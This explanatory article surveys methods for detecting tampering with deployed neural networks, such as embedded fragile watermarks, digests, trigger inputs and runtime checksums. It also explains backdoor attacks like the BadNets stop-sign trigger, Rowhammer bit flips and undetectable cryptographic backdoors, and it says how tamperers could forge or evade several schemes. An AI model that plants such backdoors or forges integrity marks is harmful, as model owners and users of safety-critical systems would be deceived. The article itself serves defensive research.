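# Trapdoors and embedded watermarks for detecting tampering with deployed neural networks

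## Tampering with a deployed model and the patterns that can expose it

A trained neural network consists of a large file of numbers and a program that uses them to turn inputs into answers. The company that trains the network often gives the file to someone else to run, such as a cloud provider, a customer or a car manufacturer. After that, the company may see only the answers, and changing a few of the numbers can leave nearly all of those answers the same. Tampering is any change to the model that the company did not authorise, from a single flipped bit to the replacement of the whole model. To detect it, the company can hide a pattern in the numbers, train the network to give agreed answers to a few secret inputs, or search the finished network for inputs whose answers a small change will disturb. Much of the literature calls these patterns watermarks, after the marks that publishers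 hide in images.

The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier that a company trains and uploads to an outside host. Cars send photographs to the host and get back the names of the signs.

### A classifier with three weights

The photographs are the classifier's inputs and the names of signs are its labels. The network processes each photograph in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed numbers called weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for every label, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. Training searches for weights that make the answers match the known labels of a large set of examples.

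Real networks have millions of weights, but three are enough to show the problem. Suppose the company only has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, and that some earlier step has boiled each photograph down to three numbers between 0 and 1: how red the sign is (*r*), how eight-sided it is (*c*), and how much of a yellow sticker shows on it (*t*). The classifier computes

score = 2*r* + 1*c* + 0*t* − 1.5

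and answers "stop" if the score is above zero, "speed limit" if not. The weights are 2, 1 and 0. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly zero, where the preferred label changes.

A clear stop sign with *r* = *c* = 0.9 scores 1.2. A faded one, with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.52, scores 0.02, barely enough for "stop". If someone lowers the first weight from 2 to 1.9, the clear sign's score drops to 1.11 and it keeps its label, but the faded sign's score drops to −0.03 and it is labelled a speed limit. An owner who had kept the faded photograph and its old label could detect the change by running the photograph again, but would miss it by testing only clear signs.

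A more careful tamperer would leave that weight alone and change the sticker's weight from 0 to −5. Signs without a sticker, including the faded one, keep the same scores, so neither owner detects the change. A clear stop sign with a full sticker now scores −3.8, and the car doesn't stop. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer when a trigger, here the sticker, is present.

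*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoored classifier of American street signs that mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note for a speed limit sign. The classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, so the usual test on held-out photographs would not have exposed the backdoor. After the network was retrained on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

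### Who can alter the model, and how

In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the network. Tampering with a deployed model starts later, from a version the owner trusts. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) gives the fullest account of who might tamper with it. An intermediary can swap the model file on its way to the cloud. An intruder can reach the file in storage through a weakness in the storage service or the operating-system image. The host, which has full read and write access to the file, can also tamper with it.

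Intruders mostly want the model to give wrong answers. One way to cause them is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, in this case mislabelled ones. He et al. did this to a traffic-sign classifier that was 95.6% accurate until it got 98.6% of stop signs wrong. In a variant, it classified 87.3% of stop signs as a 100 km/h speed limit. An owner who tested a handful of stop signs would have caught the attack, but the owner does not know which sign the attacker picked. A backdoor is harder to find this way because it causes errors only when the input contains a trigger, which the owner would also have to guess.

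A host may tamper with a model to save money. It can prune the model (set the less important weights to zero), quantize it (store each weight in fewer bits), or secretly replace it with a smaller one, while the customer keeps paying for the original. He et al. cite a case in which compression made a well-known image classifier 49 times smaller with a 0.33% loss in accuracy, which hardly any customer would notice from the answers.

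Some tampering requires no access to the model file. Memory chips have a defect called Rowhammer. If a program reads one row of cells fast enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring row until a bit there flips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that this works on a graphics card of the kind that runs neural networks. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares the card with the victim. He looks for weak cells in his own memory, then gets the victim's weights placed in them. The attack produced only eight flips across the four memory banks tested, but one can be enough if it hits the right bit. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight multiplies a typical small value by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. In five image classifiers, a single flip of this sort cut accuracy by 56% to 80%.

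The attack assumes that the card's error-correcting memory is off, a setting that some cloud providers let customers choose. Lin and colleagues left attacks with it on to future work. Operators don't need a watermark to notice that a classifier has stopped working. Changes that are harder to notice are more worrying, and earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite had already used bit flips to insert backdoors. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who do not know the weights.

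Some vendors ship a model to the customer instead of placing it with a host. *DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers this case, in which the vendor may never get access to the model again. The threats are insiders and break-ins on the customer's side, and the customer has to run the check for tampering.

In this threat model, He and colleagues make no assumption about how the model was produced. If a dishonest trainer planted a backdoor before the owner received the model, the owner's reference copy would contain it too, and a faithful deployment would pass the check. They also exclude hosts that keep the correct weights but run them incorrectly.

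### What the checker can see

A checker with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. In this field the terms describe the checker's access, though papers on attacks often use them for what the attacker can see.

The vendor's customer in *DeepiSign-G* has the model file and can make a white-box check, but the owner of the hosted traffic-sign classifier usually cannot. The owner could ask the host for a digest of the file, a short value computed from it by a cryptographic hash function. But as He and colleagues point out, a dishonest host can compute the digest from an untouched copy and serve a different model to the cars. Asking for the whole file proves no more, because the host can send that untouched copy. The owner therefore has to query the service like any other user, with inputs that look ordinary enough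 for the host not to single them out, and compare the answers with those of a reference copy. The host decides whether to return a probability for every label, a short ranking or just the top label, and less detailed answers give the owner less information for the check.

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) classifies methods by whether they need the model's weights to make the pattern and whether they need them to check it. Many methods need the weights only to make the pattern, which suits an owner who keeps a copy of the model. Some don't need them at either stage. Gao and colleagues found no method that needs the weights only for the check, and such a method would have no obvious use.

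### Marks that last and marks that break

The first watermarks for neural networks were meant to help a company recognise copies of its own model, not to detect tampering. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed them for this purpose in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* and believed that nobody had tried this before. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, more cautiously call the method one of the first to write a message of several bits into the weights.

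The method is simple enough to give in full. The owner picks one layer and averages its filters (the small blocks of weights that the layer slides over an image) into a single list of numbers *w*. He also draws a secret table *X* of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit *j*, he multiplies row *j* of the table by *w*, entry by entry, and adds up:

*b*<sub>j</sub> = 1 if Σ<sub>i</sub> *X*<sub>ji</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

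To embed the message, the model's owner adds a term to the ordinary training loss *E*<sub>0</sub>, which is high when labels are wrong. Uchida and colleagues minimise *E*<sub>0</sub> + λ*E*<sub>R</sub>, where *E*<sub>R</sub> is high when bits of the message are wrong and λ, which they set to 0.01, controls how much the message counts. A large network has many sets of weights that do its task about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also encodes the message. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a layer whose weights, averaged across its filters, formed a list of 576 numbers, and the message was still complete after they pruned 65% of the parameters.

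That last result is why a robust watermark is good for proving ownership but useless for showing tampering. If the host pruned the traffic-sign classifier that hard, the extracted watermark would be identical. A fragile watermark is meant to break at the slightest change. Gao and colleagues date this line of work to 2019, when He, Zhang and Lee presented the first sensitive inputs at a computer-vision conference (preprint 2018). By 2024 they counted nearly twenty significant works, mostly on image classifiers.

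A semi-fragile watermark falls between robust and fragile watermarks and is meant to survive permitted changes but break under harmful ones. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Yuan and others that allows pruning and quantization but flags backdoors. Whether this suits an owner depends on the contract. A company that quantizes its own models before shipping them doesn't want an alarm each time, but if a host has promised to run the full model, quantizing it breaks the contract. The line between permitted and harmful changes is also hard to set, because someone has to tune the balance between two terms in a formula for each case.

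Uchida et al. embed their mark, so the model they ship differs from the one they would otherwise have trained. In the small example, the faded stop sign already existed, and the owner only had to find it. Gao et al. propose calling this search "generation" because it leaves the weights unchanged. Other writers use "fingerprint", but the word has two meanings. Boenisch (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, uses it for existing features of a model that help to identify stolen copies, while He et al. use it for inputs that reveal a change. An ownership fingerprint should stay the same when a thief modifies the model, whereas a sensitive input is useful only if the model's answer to it changes.

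### Two things called a trapdoor

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) use "trapdoor" for a weakness that the defender plants in a model on purpose. They use trapdoors to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that an intact model gets them wrong. An attacker finds these by searching for the smallest change that flips the label. Shan and colleagues train the model to have an artificial shortcut to the wrong label, easier to find than any natural one, and record the internal activity that the shortcut causes. The attacker's search finds the shortcut, and a filter that screens incoming inputs recognises the resulting input by that activity. The defender plants a trapdoor much as an attacker plants a backdoor, but intends it for attackers to find by accident rather than for the defender's own use with a known trigger.

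In cryptography, a trapdoor is a secret that makes a hard computation easy for whoever holds it. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, but only someone who knows one of them can quickly undo the multiplication. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of secret to neural networks, using the terms "backdoor" and "key". Someone with the key can slightly alter any input to get the answer they want. Without the key, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of querying will find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, which makes the backdoor hard to detect with black-box checks. A model's owner can use the same machinery too. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), the owner gives each user a signature, and the model does well on that user's set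 of test inputs only when the right signature comes with them. Calling this sort of secret a key and reserving "trapdoor" for the planted weakness avoids confusion.

The trapdoor of Shan and colleagues detects manipulated inputs, such as a doctored sign, to a model whose weights are unchanged. It was not built to detect tampering in the sense used so far. It also relies on the attacker having no access to the filter, but a host that runs both the model and the filter can switch the filter off.

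### How good is a check?

The sensitivity of a check is the probability that its result changes under a stated kind of tampering. The kind must be stated because a check can catch nearly all fine-tuning and miss a single flipped bit. A figure of 90% can also mean different things in different papers, because they measure sensitivity differently. Gao and colleagues found that some report the fraction of repeated tampering trials that the check detects, some report the share of sensitive inputs whose outputs change after one modification, and others report whether the inputs keep responding as fine-tuning continues.

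The false alarm rate is the share of untampered models, or of ordinary inputs, that a check flags. Boenisch lists a low rate among the requirements for ownership watermarks, where a false alarm means accusing an honest company of theft, and notes that a scheme that flagged every model as stolen would never miss a stolen one. An integrity check that always raised an alarm would likewise catch all tampering but be useless.

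Using more sensitive inputs tends to raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If tampering flips the model's prediction on each of five inputs with probability 0.6, and the flips are independent, the chance that at least one flips is 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or 99%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because predictions for inputs near the same stretch of decision boundary will often flip together. If harmless rounding differences also flip each prediction once in a hundred runs, five inputs give a false alarm 4.9% of the time, or about eighteen times a year for an owner who checks daily.

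Fidelity is how well the marked model still does its task. A method that only searches for inputs leaves the model unchanged, so it loses no fidelity. For embedded marks, the usual measure is accuracy before and after embedding. Uchida and colleagues report a test error of 8.04% without the mark and 7.97% with it, on 10,000 small photographs. The difference of seven photographs is too small to suggest that the mark improved the network, but it is fair evidence that the mark did no noticeable harm. Their cruder variants, which wrote each bit into a single averaged weight or into the difference between two, had errors of 8.21% and 8.37%.

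## Integrity marks hidden in the weights

A checker who can read the weights can look for a mark stored in them instead of using test photographs. In the basic method, the owner divides the weights into blocks, computes a digest of each block, and writes that digest into places in the block where small changes barely affect the output. Later, the checker extracts the digest from each block, computes a new one from the weights, and compares the two. If they differ, the block has changed.

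### Writing a digest into 256 weights

A weight usually has 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent that sets the scale, and 23 give the fraction, which holds the significant digits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit, which matters least, changes the weight by at most one part in 2<sup>23</sup>, about one in eight million. For example, it changes 0.1, which a computer stores as roughly 0.1000000015, to 0.0999999940.

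SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest. The owner picks 256 weights as carriers and overwrites the lowest fraction bit of each with one bit of the digest. About half of the carriers will already hold the right bit, so only about 128 weights change. ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11 million weights, and a change this small should not visibly affect its accuracy.

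The digest has to leave out the carrier bits. If the owner computed it over the complete file, writing it in would change the file, so the checker's digest wouldn't match the stored one and an untouched model would fail the check. Avoiding this would require a digest that is still correct after insertion, and the only known way to find one is trial and error, with odds of about one in 2<sup>256</sup> per attempt. It is much easier for the owner and checker both to set the 256 carrier bits to zero before computing the digest. The check still covers the carriers, because flipping one changes the extracted digest, which then no longer matches the computed one.

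This procedure catches accidents but not a tamperer who knows how it works. They can change the weights, set the carriers to zero, compute the new digest and write it into the carriers, and the model will pass. SHA-256 contains no secret, so the owner has to add one, either by choosing the carriers with a secret key or by mixing a key into the digest. Anyone who holds the key to check the model can then also forge the mark. A digital signature avoids this, because the owner signs with a private key and everyone else checks with a public one. A common kind of signature is 512 bits long, so it would need 512 carriers.

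Block size determines how precisely a failed check locates a change. A single digest for the whole model shows only that something has changed. With blocks of 1,024 weights, a failed check narrows the search to one block, but the 256-bit digest takes up the lowest bit of every fourth weight. A block of fewer than 256 weights cannot hold the full digest in its lowest bits, so the designer has to use more bits of each weight or a shorter digest. With a 16-bit digest, a random change has a 1 in 65,536 chance of escaping detection.

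### A mark that the recipient can remove

A watermark that overwrites bits in the weights destroys their old values. Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, object that this permanently damages the integrity the mark is meant to protect, which they consider unacceptable in medical, military and legal uses. They instead use histogram shifting, a reversible method from image watermarking.

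The method works on whole numbers, many of which must be equal. From each weight, Guan and colleagues take the second and third significant digits, keep the sign, and add 128. A weight of 0.01372 gives 37 and then 165. Among the resulting numbers, one value is the most common, and somewhere above it is a value that does not occur at all. Suppose that the most common value is 131, the unused value is 134, and the sequence begins

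130, 131, 132, 131, 133, 131, 130, 131.

The owner first raises every 132 and 133 by one, which leaves 132 free. Each original 131 can now carry one bit: it stays at 131 for a 0 and becomes 132 for a 1. With the message 1, 0, 1, 1 the sequence becomes

130, 132, 133, 131, 134, 132, 130, 132.

The recipient reads each 131 as a 0 and each 132 as a 1, then lowers every number from 132 to 134 by one, which restores the original sequence.

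Adding one to the third significant digit changes a weight by 0.1% to 1%, thousands of times as much as flipping its lowest bit, so it matters more which weights are changed. Guan and colleagues run sample images through the network and record the average output of each filter. Following work on pruning, they treat a filter's weights as unimportant if its output hardly varies from image to image. They hide the mark in such filters in the last three convolutional layers.

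Restoring the weights also removes the need to exclude the carrier bits from the digest. The owner computes the digest of the original model and embeds it in the weights. The recipient extracts that digest, restores the original model and computes its digest again.

Guan and colleagues tested five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's top five. They hid up to 88,474 bits in a single layer, far more than a digest needs. Their abstract says accuracy changed by less than 0.5% either way, but MobileNet, a compact network, fell from 76.8% to 76.2% with marks in three layers. After extracting the marks, they restored the weights of all five models without error. For the integrity check, they embedded a SHA-256 digest in one layer of ResNet152 and report that they detected every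 modification, wherever they made it. They don't say how many trials they ran, but a miss would be surprising with a digest of that length.

Their security argument is weaker. It relies on nobody knowing how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, but a tamperer who can extract the mark doesn't need to find any. He can restore the original model, change it and embed a new digest. Guan and colleagues encrypt the details that extraction requires, which stops outsiders from extracting the mark. In their scenario, though, others download the model from a server and check it, and everyone who can check it has those details. The restored model also carries no mark, so a recipient who runs it needs some other way to detect later tampering.

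Guan and colleagues left locating and repairing changes to future work. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, a successor by Huang and others embeds a hash tree, in which each digest summarises those below it, but still locates changes imprecisely. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) points out that image watermarking methods expect unsigned integers, while weights are floating-point numbers. It proposes a reversible scheme based on rounding to prescribed levels.

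### Spreading the mark across a block

Transform methods detect tampering without a digest of the weights. They turn a block of weights into the same number of coefficients, each a weighted sum of all the weights in the block. The owner hides a message in the coefficients and converts them back into weights. If someone later alters one weight, many coefficients change and the message comes out garbled.

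*NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) proposes a scheme of this kind for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. It uses the Karhunen-Loève transform, which computes weighted sums that depend on a chosen set of data. An earlier paper on images, *Fragile watermarking using Karhunen-Loève transform* (Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu), derived the transform from a secret image, so that nobody without the image could compute the coefficients. It corrected for rounding with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. NeuNAC also uses a genetic algorithm and can locate a change to within a block, but according to the survey by Gao and colleagues, it does not detect every change.

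Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal (2021), in *DeepiSign*, hide a secret and its hash in an image classifier. They used a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine variation but left half of the coefficients unavailable for hiding. Their later scheme, DeepiSign-G, uses the Walsh-Hadamard transform instead, which requires only additions and subtractions and a final scaling. For four weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the coefficients are

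(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/2, (*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*)/2, (*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)/2 and (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)/2.

The transform turns the weights 0.10, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.06 into the coefficients 0.09, −0.01, 0.05 and 0.07. Raising the first weight to 0.14 raises all four coefficients by 0.02. Applying the same transform to the coefficients gives back the weights.

Abuadbba and colleagues use a secret key to scatter the weights over blocks of up to 2,048. They multiply the coefficients by a power of ten, round them to integers, and store one bit of the message in each of about 1% of them, among the lowest four bits. The message ends with its own hash, so the checker needs the key but not a copy of the message. The hash covers only the message, so the check detects changed weights only if the changes corrupt the message.

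In tests on three image networks and a network that classifies film reviews, embedding the marks left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places. After one batch of retraining on doctored faces, 48.9% of the extracted bits were wrong, close to the 50% expected from random bits. The backdoor then worked on only 1.5% of the doctored images, so the check detected the tampering well before the attack had succeeded. In a traffic-sign classifier, zeroing the 512 weights that lead to the "stop" label made 4.34% of the bits wrong.

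Abuadbba and colleagues also added random noise to 0.00001% of the weights in ResNet18, or about one weight. The error rate was 0.0099%, or roughly eleven of the 110,000 hidden bits. This fits the design, in which a block of 2,048 weights holds about twenty bits and a large change to one weight flips about half of them. The chance that such a change leaves all twenty intact is about one in a million.

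Abuadbba and colleagues call these changes minute, but only their number is small. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is far larger than most weights in a trained network. The check can miss very small changes. In a block of 2,048, changing one weight moves each coefficient by only about 1/45 of the change. With seven decimal places, as in Abuadbba and colleagues' example, rounding removes the effect of a change of less than about two millionths. A change that small to a single weight is almost certainly harmless, though a digest would have detected it. A more serious weakness is that the customer needs the key to run the check, so an insider on the customer's side who has the key can alter the weights and embed the message again. Such insiders are one of the threats the scheme is meant to protect against.

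### Low-order bits that hold a backup

If the owner overwrites more of each weight, the mark can help repair damage as well as detect it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *DNN self-embedding watermarking*, replace the lowest 12 bits of every weight with information about the weights themselves, changing each weight by less than one part in 2,000. The scheme identifies which block of weights was changed and restores part of the lost performance. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, say it detects all tampering. In their comparison, it did not reduce accuracy on two small networks, but reduced it by 0.01 percentage points on ResNet18 and 0.31 on ResNet50.

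Their own scheme goes further. It shuffles the weights of a layer with a secret key and arranges them in a ring, so that each weight has a predecessor and a successor. It then assigns the 32 bits of each weight as follows:

- The first 11 bits (the sign, the exponent and two fraction bits) keep their values.
- The next bit is free for restoring accuracy.
- A mutual check combines the weight's first 11 bits with those of its predecessor and the key. The text gives this field eight bits, but the layout only adds up to 32 with eleven.
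- The last nine bits are a self-check, computed from the 23 bits before them.

If a weight fails its checks, its successor's mutual check can be used to recover the damaged weight's first 11 bits. The rest of the fraction is lost, so the repaired weight can be off by up to a quarter. Repair fails if the successor is damaged too. With 20% of the weights damaged at random, repair fails for one damaged weight in five, or 4% of all weights. With half of them damaged, it fails for 25% of all weights. This fits the experiments, in which the three larger networks recovered as long as less than 20% of the weights had changed. Gao and colleagues attacked only the first layer of each network in these tests.

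Overwriting so many bits lowered ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 73.93% to 58.27%, and ResNet18's from 71.89% to 64.16%. To recover the accuracy, the scheme adjusts the free bit in some of the weights so that each moves in the direction that reduces the error, and keeps the adjustment if accuracy improves. Afterwards, both networks scored slightly above their original accuracy. However, the algorithm uses accuracy on the test set to decide which adjustments to keep, so the final scores are probably higher than they would be on a separate set of photographs.

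The self-check also has a flaw as written. Gao and colleagues compute it as the remainder when the preceding 23 bits, read as a number, are divided by 512, which is the same as taking the last nine of those bits. Flipping the free bit, which can change a weight by up to an eighth, therefore alters neither the self-check nor the mutual check, and a tamperer could do this to every weight without being detected. They mention that another hash function could replace the remainder, and a keyed one would fix this flaw.

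| Scheme | Where the mark sits | Largest accuracy loss | Location of a change | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Middle digits of unimportant filters | 0.6 points | None | None, but the mark comes out cleanly |
| NeuNAC, by Botta and colleagues | Transform coefficients | Some loss | Block | None |
| DeepiSign-G, by Abuadbba and colleagues | About 1% of transform coefficients | None measured | None reported | None |
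| Zhao and colleagues | Lowest 12 bits of every weight | 0.31 points | Block | Partial |
| Self-mutual check, by Gao and colleagues | Lowest 20 bits, plus one free bit | 15.7 points before adjustment, none after | Single weight | First 11 bits of a weight |

### Why not keep the digest somewhere else?

The owner could instead compute a SHA-256 digest of the model, store it outside the model, and compare it later with a fresh digest. This detects any changed bit without altering the weights or reducing accuracy. Because an embedded mark alters some weights, it needs an advantage over a digest to justify its use.

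One possible advantage of an embedded mark is that it can locate tampering. A single digest for a whole model cannot locate or repair tampering, a limit Gao and colleagues attribute to hashes in general, but an owner can locate changes by storing a digest for each block of weights. For ResNet18, blocks of 2,048 weights would require about 5,400 digests, or 172 kilobytes beside a 44-megabyte model. Locating changes to individual weights this way takes more storage, since even a 16-bit check for each weight would take half as much space as the model. An owner with a clean copy can compare the two files and find the exact bits that changed. MPAI, a standards body, lists detecting and locating changes with a fragile watermark as a use case, but in its description the owner runs the check, and an owner can keep a list of digests as easily as a watermark key.

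Repair is a better argument for embedding marks in the weights, since a digest can't restore a weight. But the owner normally has a clean copy of the model, which restores all 32 bits of a weight, while the self-mutual check restores 11. Embedded repair is useful only on a device that must keep running, has no connection to the owner, and has no room for a second copy of the model.

Abuadbba and colleagues argue that a check should be kept with the model, because if a separate signature is lost or altered, the customer can no longer tell whether the model is intact. Protecting signatures may also require certificate authorities, and a company with many models has to store a signature and a set of records for each. Most of these problems also apply to embedded marks. Losing the watermark key makes the check impossible, and that key must stay secret, whereas the public key for a signature need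 not. A signature can also be stored in the model file's header, and a customer can treat a missing signature as a failed check.

Some conversion tools copy only the weights from a model file. They would drop a signature in the header but keep a mark hidden in the weights, along with any records hidden with it. In ResNet18, DeepiSign-G hides 110,000 bits, enough for about 14 kilobytes of records on the vendor, the training data and authorised changes.

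Conversion also leads to the claim that digests are too strict. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that editing a comment in a model file should not count as tampering, and that a checker may be unable to compute a digest of the model. Editing a comment does not change the digest if the owner computes it only from the names, dimensions and values of the weights, in a fixed order. Only black-box checkers are unable to compute a digest, because anyone who can read the weights to extract a mark can also compute their digest.

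Embedded marks tolerate changes to the numbers no better than an ordinary digest does. Rounding the weights to 16 bits leaves at most ten fraction bits, which erases a mark stored in the lowest twelve of the original fraction bits. *Find the Lady* studies another harmless change, reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections, which leaves the output the same or nearly the same. Reordering would break a digest and any mark whose extractor reads weights at fixed positions. Both kinds of check need a way to restore the original order first.

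A separate signed digest is therefore the better white-box check for most owners. Software projects have long protected their files this way, and model signing does the same for weights.

### Checksums that run with the model

An operator who checks a digest or an embedded mark when loading the model will not detect later changes in memory. The operator could repeat the check, but a Rowhammer attack can take place between two checks. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) checks the weights each time the processor fetches them from main memory to compute an answer, and keeps the reference values outside the model, in secure memory on the processor chip.

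Li and colleagues' scheme protects networks with 8-bit weights against an attack that uses the network's gradients to find the most damaging bits. Flipping ten of these bits cuts ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%, whereas flipping 100 random bits lowers it by less than one percentage point. They ran the attack 100 times on each of two networks. All 1,000 flips in the smaller network, ResNet-20, hit the top bit of a weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. They therefore designed a check that mainly covers the top bit, which has much less overhead than a full digest.

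The check adds up the weights in a group to get a sum *M* and keeps two bits of it:

*S*<sub>A</sub> = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*<sub>B</sub> = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod 2" is 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by 128, which always changes *S*<sub>B</sub>. Suppose *M* is 300, which gives *S*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *S*<sub>B</sub> = 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of a weight of 5, the weight becomes −123 and *M* falls to 172, so the check bits change to 0 and 1. Two flips in the same direction change *M* by 256 and show up in *S*<sub>A</sub>. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and escape.

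To make such cancellation hard to arrange, Li and colleagues use a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, and they build each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer. On ResNet-18, the check caught about 9.6 of the ten flips on average.

When a group fails its check, the processor sets all its weights to zero. This changes most weights only slightly, because they are already close to zero, and it removes the large values that the attack creates from small weights to do its damage. After ten bit flips, accuracy on ResNet-18 recovered to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.69% with groups of 512. Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that accuracy recovers to above 69%, but their detailed results do not support this.

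With groups of 512, the check bits for ResNet-18 take up 5.6 kilobytes and the check adds 1.83% to the running time in simulation. A standard error-detecting code would need 36.4 kilobytes and add nearly 10%. The savings come from ignoring most of what could change. An attacker who avoids the top bit and flips the next one down needs about 30 flips instead of ten for similar damage to ResNet-20, and Li and colleagues add a third check bit to catch him. (Honey neurons, which are planted weaknesses meant to attract bit flips, address the same attack.)

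RADAR also shows that instant repair is possible without a mark in the weights, provided the chip has secure memory and the attacker has not taken over the operating system. A dishonest host could still run the model without the check. To rule that out, the owner would need evidence from the hardware about what it is running, which hardware attestation is meant to provide.

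## Secret trigger inputs trained into a model

An owner who cannot read the weights of a hosted model needs a mark that shows in the model's answers. To make one, the owner can pick inputs that no ordinary user would send, choose an answer for each, and train the model to give those answers. Later, the owner sends these trigger inputs to the host and compares the replies with the chosen answers.

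The comparison reveals different things depending on how easily a change to the weights alters the trained answers. In the three-weight classifier, a small change to one weight relabelled the faded stop sign, which had scored just above zero, but not the clear one. A trigger input therefore makes a fragile mark if its score is just above zero and a robust mark if its score is like the clear sign's.

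### One hundred abstract pictures

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, developed a robust version to prove ownership. They collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a random label, such as "automobile". They added two of these images to every training batch of 100 photographs. The trained network gave the assigned label for all 100 images. An unmarked network matched seven of the labels when it had ten to choose from, and one when it had 100. If an unmarked ten-label network guesses at random, the chance that it matches 90 or more is below one in 10<sup>77</sup>. The mark barely changed accuracy on ordinary photographs, which was 93.81% with it and 93.42% without it on CIFAR-10, and 66.51% with it and 66.64% without it on ImageNet.

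A list of images that a model mislabels doesn't prove ownership if the claimant could have compiled it after seeing the model. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a commitment in advance. The owner combines each image and each label with a secret random string and publishes the resulting values on a timestamped public record. Nobody can work out the images from these values, and the owner cannot later claim they came from different images. In a dispute, the owner gives the images, labels and random strings to a judge. The judge checks that they match the published values, that the labels are wrong for the images, and that the disputed model gives nearly all the images those same wrong labels.

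The judge has to be honest, because anyone who has seen the list can retrain the model to unlearn it. Adi and colleagues sketch a protocol in which the owner reveals about half of the images and proves the match on the rest without revealing them, but they leave an efficient implementation to future work.

To see whether a thief could remove the mark, they fine-tuned every layer for as long as the original training had taken. A network trained with the triggers from the start still gave nearly all the chosen labels. They also retrained the CIFAR-10 network on a different collection of photographs. When they put its old output layer back for the check, it still gave 72% of the chosen labels.

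Like the watermark of Uchida and colleagues, this one is useful for claiming ownership but poor at detecting tampering. A host could retrain every layer of the traffic-sign classifier, and it would still give the trigger inputs the expected labels. Checking those labels would therefore reveal only drastic changes.

### Trigger inputs near the boundary

*Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to detect tampering and presents the result as the first fragile watermark that needs only black-box access. That is true of watermarks trained into a model, but He and colleagues had already published a black-box method that detects tampering with sensitive inputs and leaves the model unchanged.

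The owner starts with a secret key, which a program expands into a set of random-looking images. The labels cycle through the classes in order, so with ten classes, image 0 gets label 0, image 9 gets label 9, and image 10 gets label 0 again. The owner can therefore recreate the whole set from the key.

Next, the owner fine-tunes a finished classifier in two alternating stages. The first stage uses all the trigger images and a random tenth of the training photographs, with the ordinary loss. On its own, it would produce a robust mark. The second stage uses only the trigger images and adds a term to the loss:

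loss = −log *p*<sub>label</sub> + α Var(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>C</sub>)

*p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>C</sub> are the probabilities that the model gives to the *C* labels, and *p*<sub>label</sub> is the probability of the agreed one. Var is their variance, which is zero when all labels are equally likely and highest when one label has all the probability. Minimising the first term raises the agreed label's probability, minimising the second makes the probabilities more equal, and α sets the balance between them. With ten labels and α = 100, the loss is lowest when the agreed label has a probability of about 0.27 and the other nine have about 0.08 each. With α = 0, the agreed label's probability would climb towards 1. The agreed label is the most likely in both cases, but with the larger α its lead is so small that a small change in the weights can make the model choose another label.

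The owner repeats the two stages until the network gives every trigger image its agreed label and is acceptably accurate on held-out photographs. Zhu and colleagues plotted the network's internal features for 5,000 ordinary images and 36 trigger images. After fragile embedding, the triggers had moved from the middle of each class's cluster towards the boundaries.

To check the model, the owner sends it the trigger images and needs only the top label for each. A single wrong label counts as tampering. The owner also counts how many triggers fall into each class and compares the spread of those counts with the original. Because the owner assigned the labels evenly, tampering can only increase the spread or leave it unchanged, and a large increase suggests heavy damage. This second measure would miss two triggers that had swapped labels, but the first would catch them.

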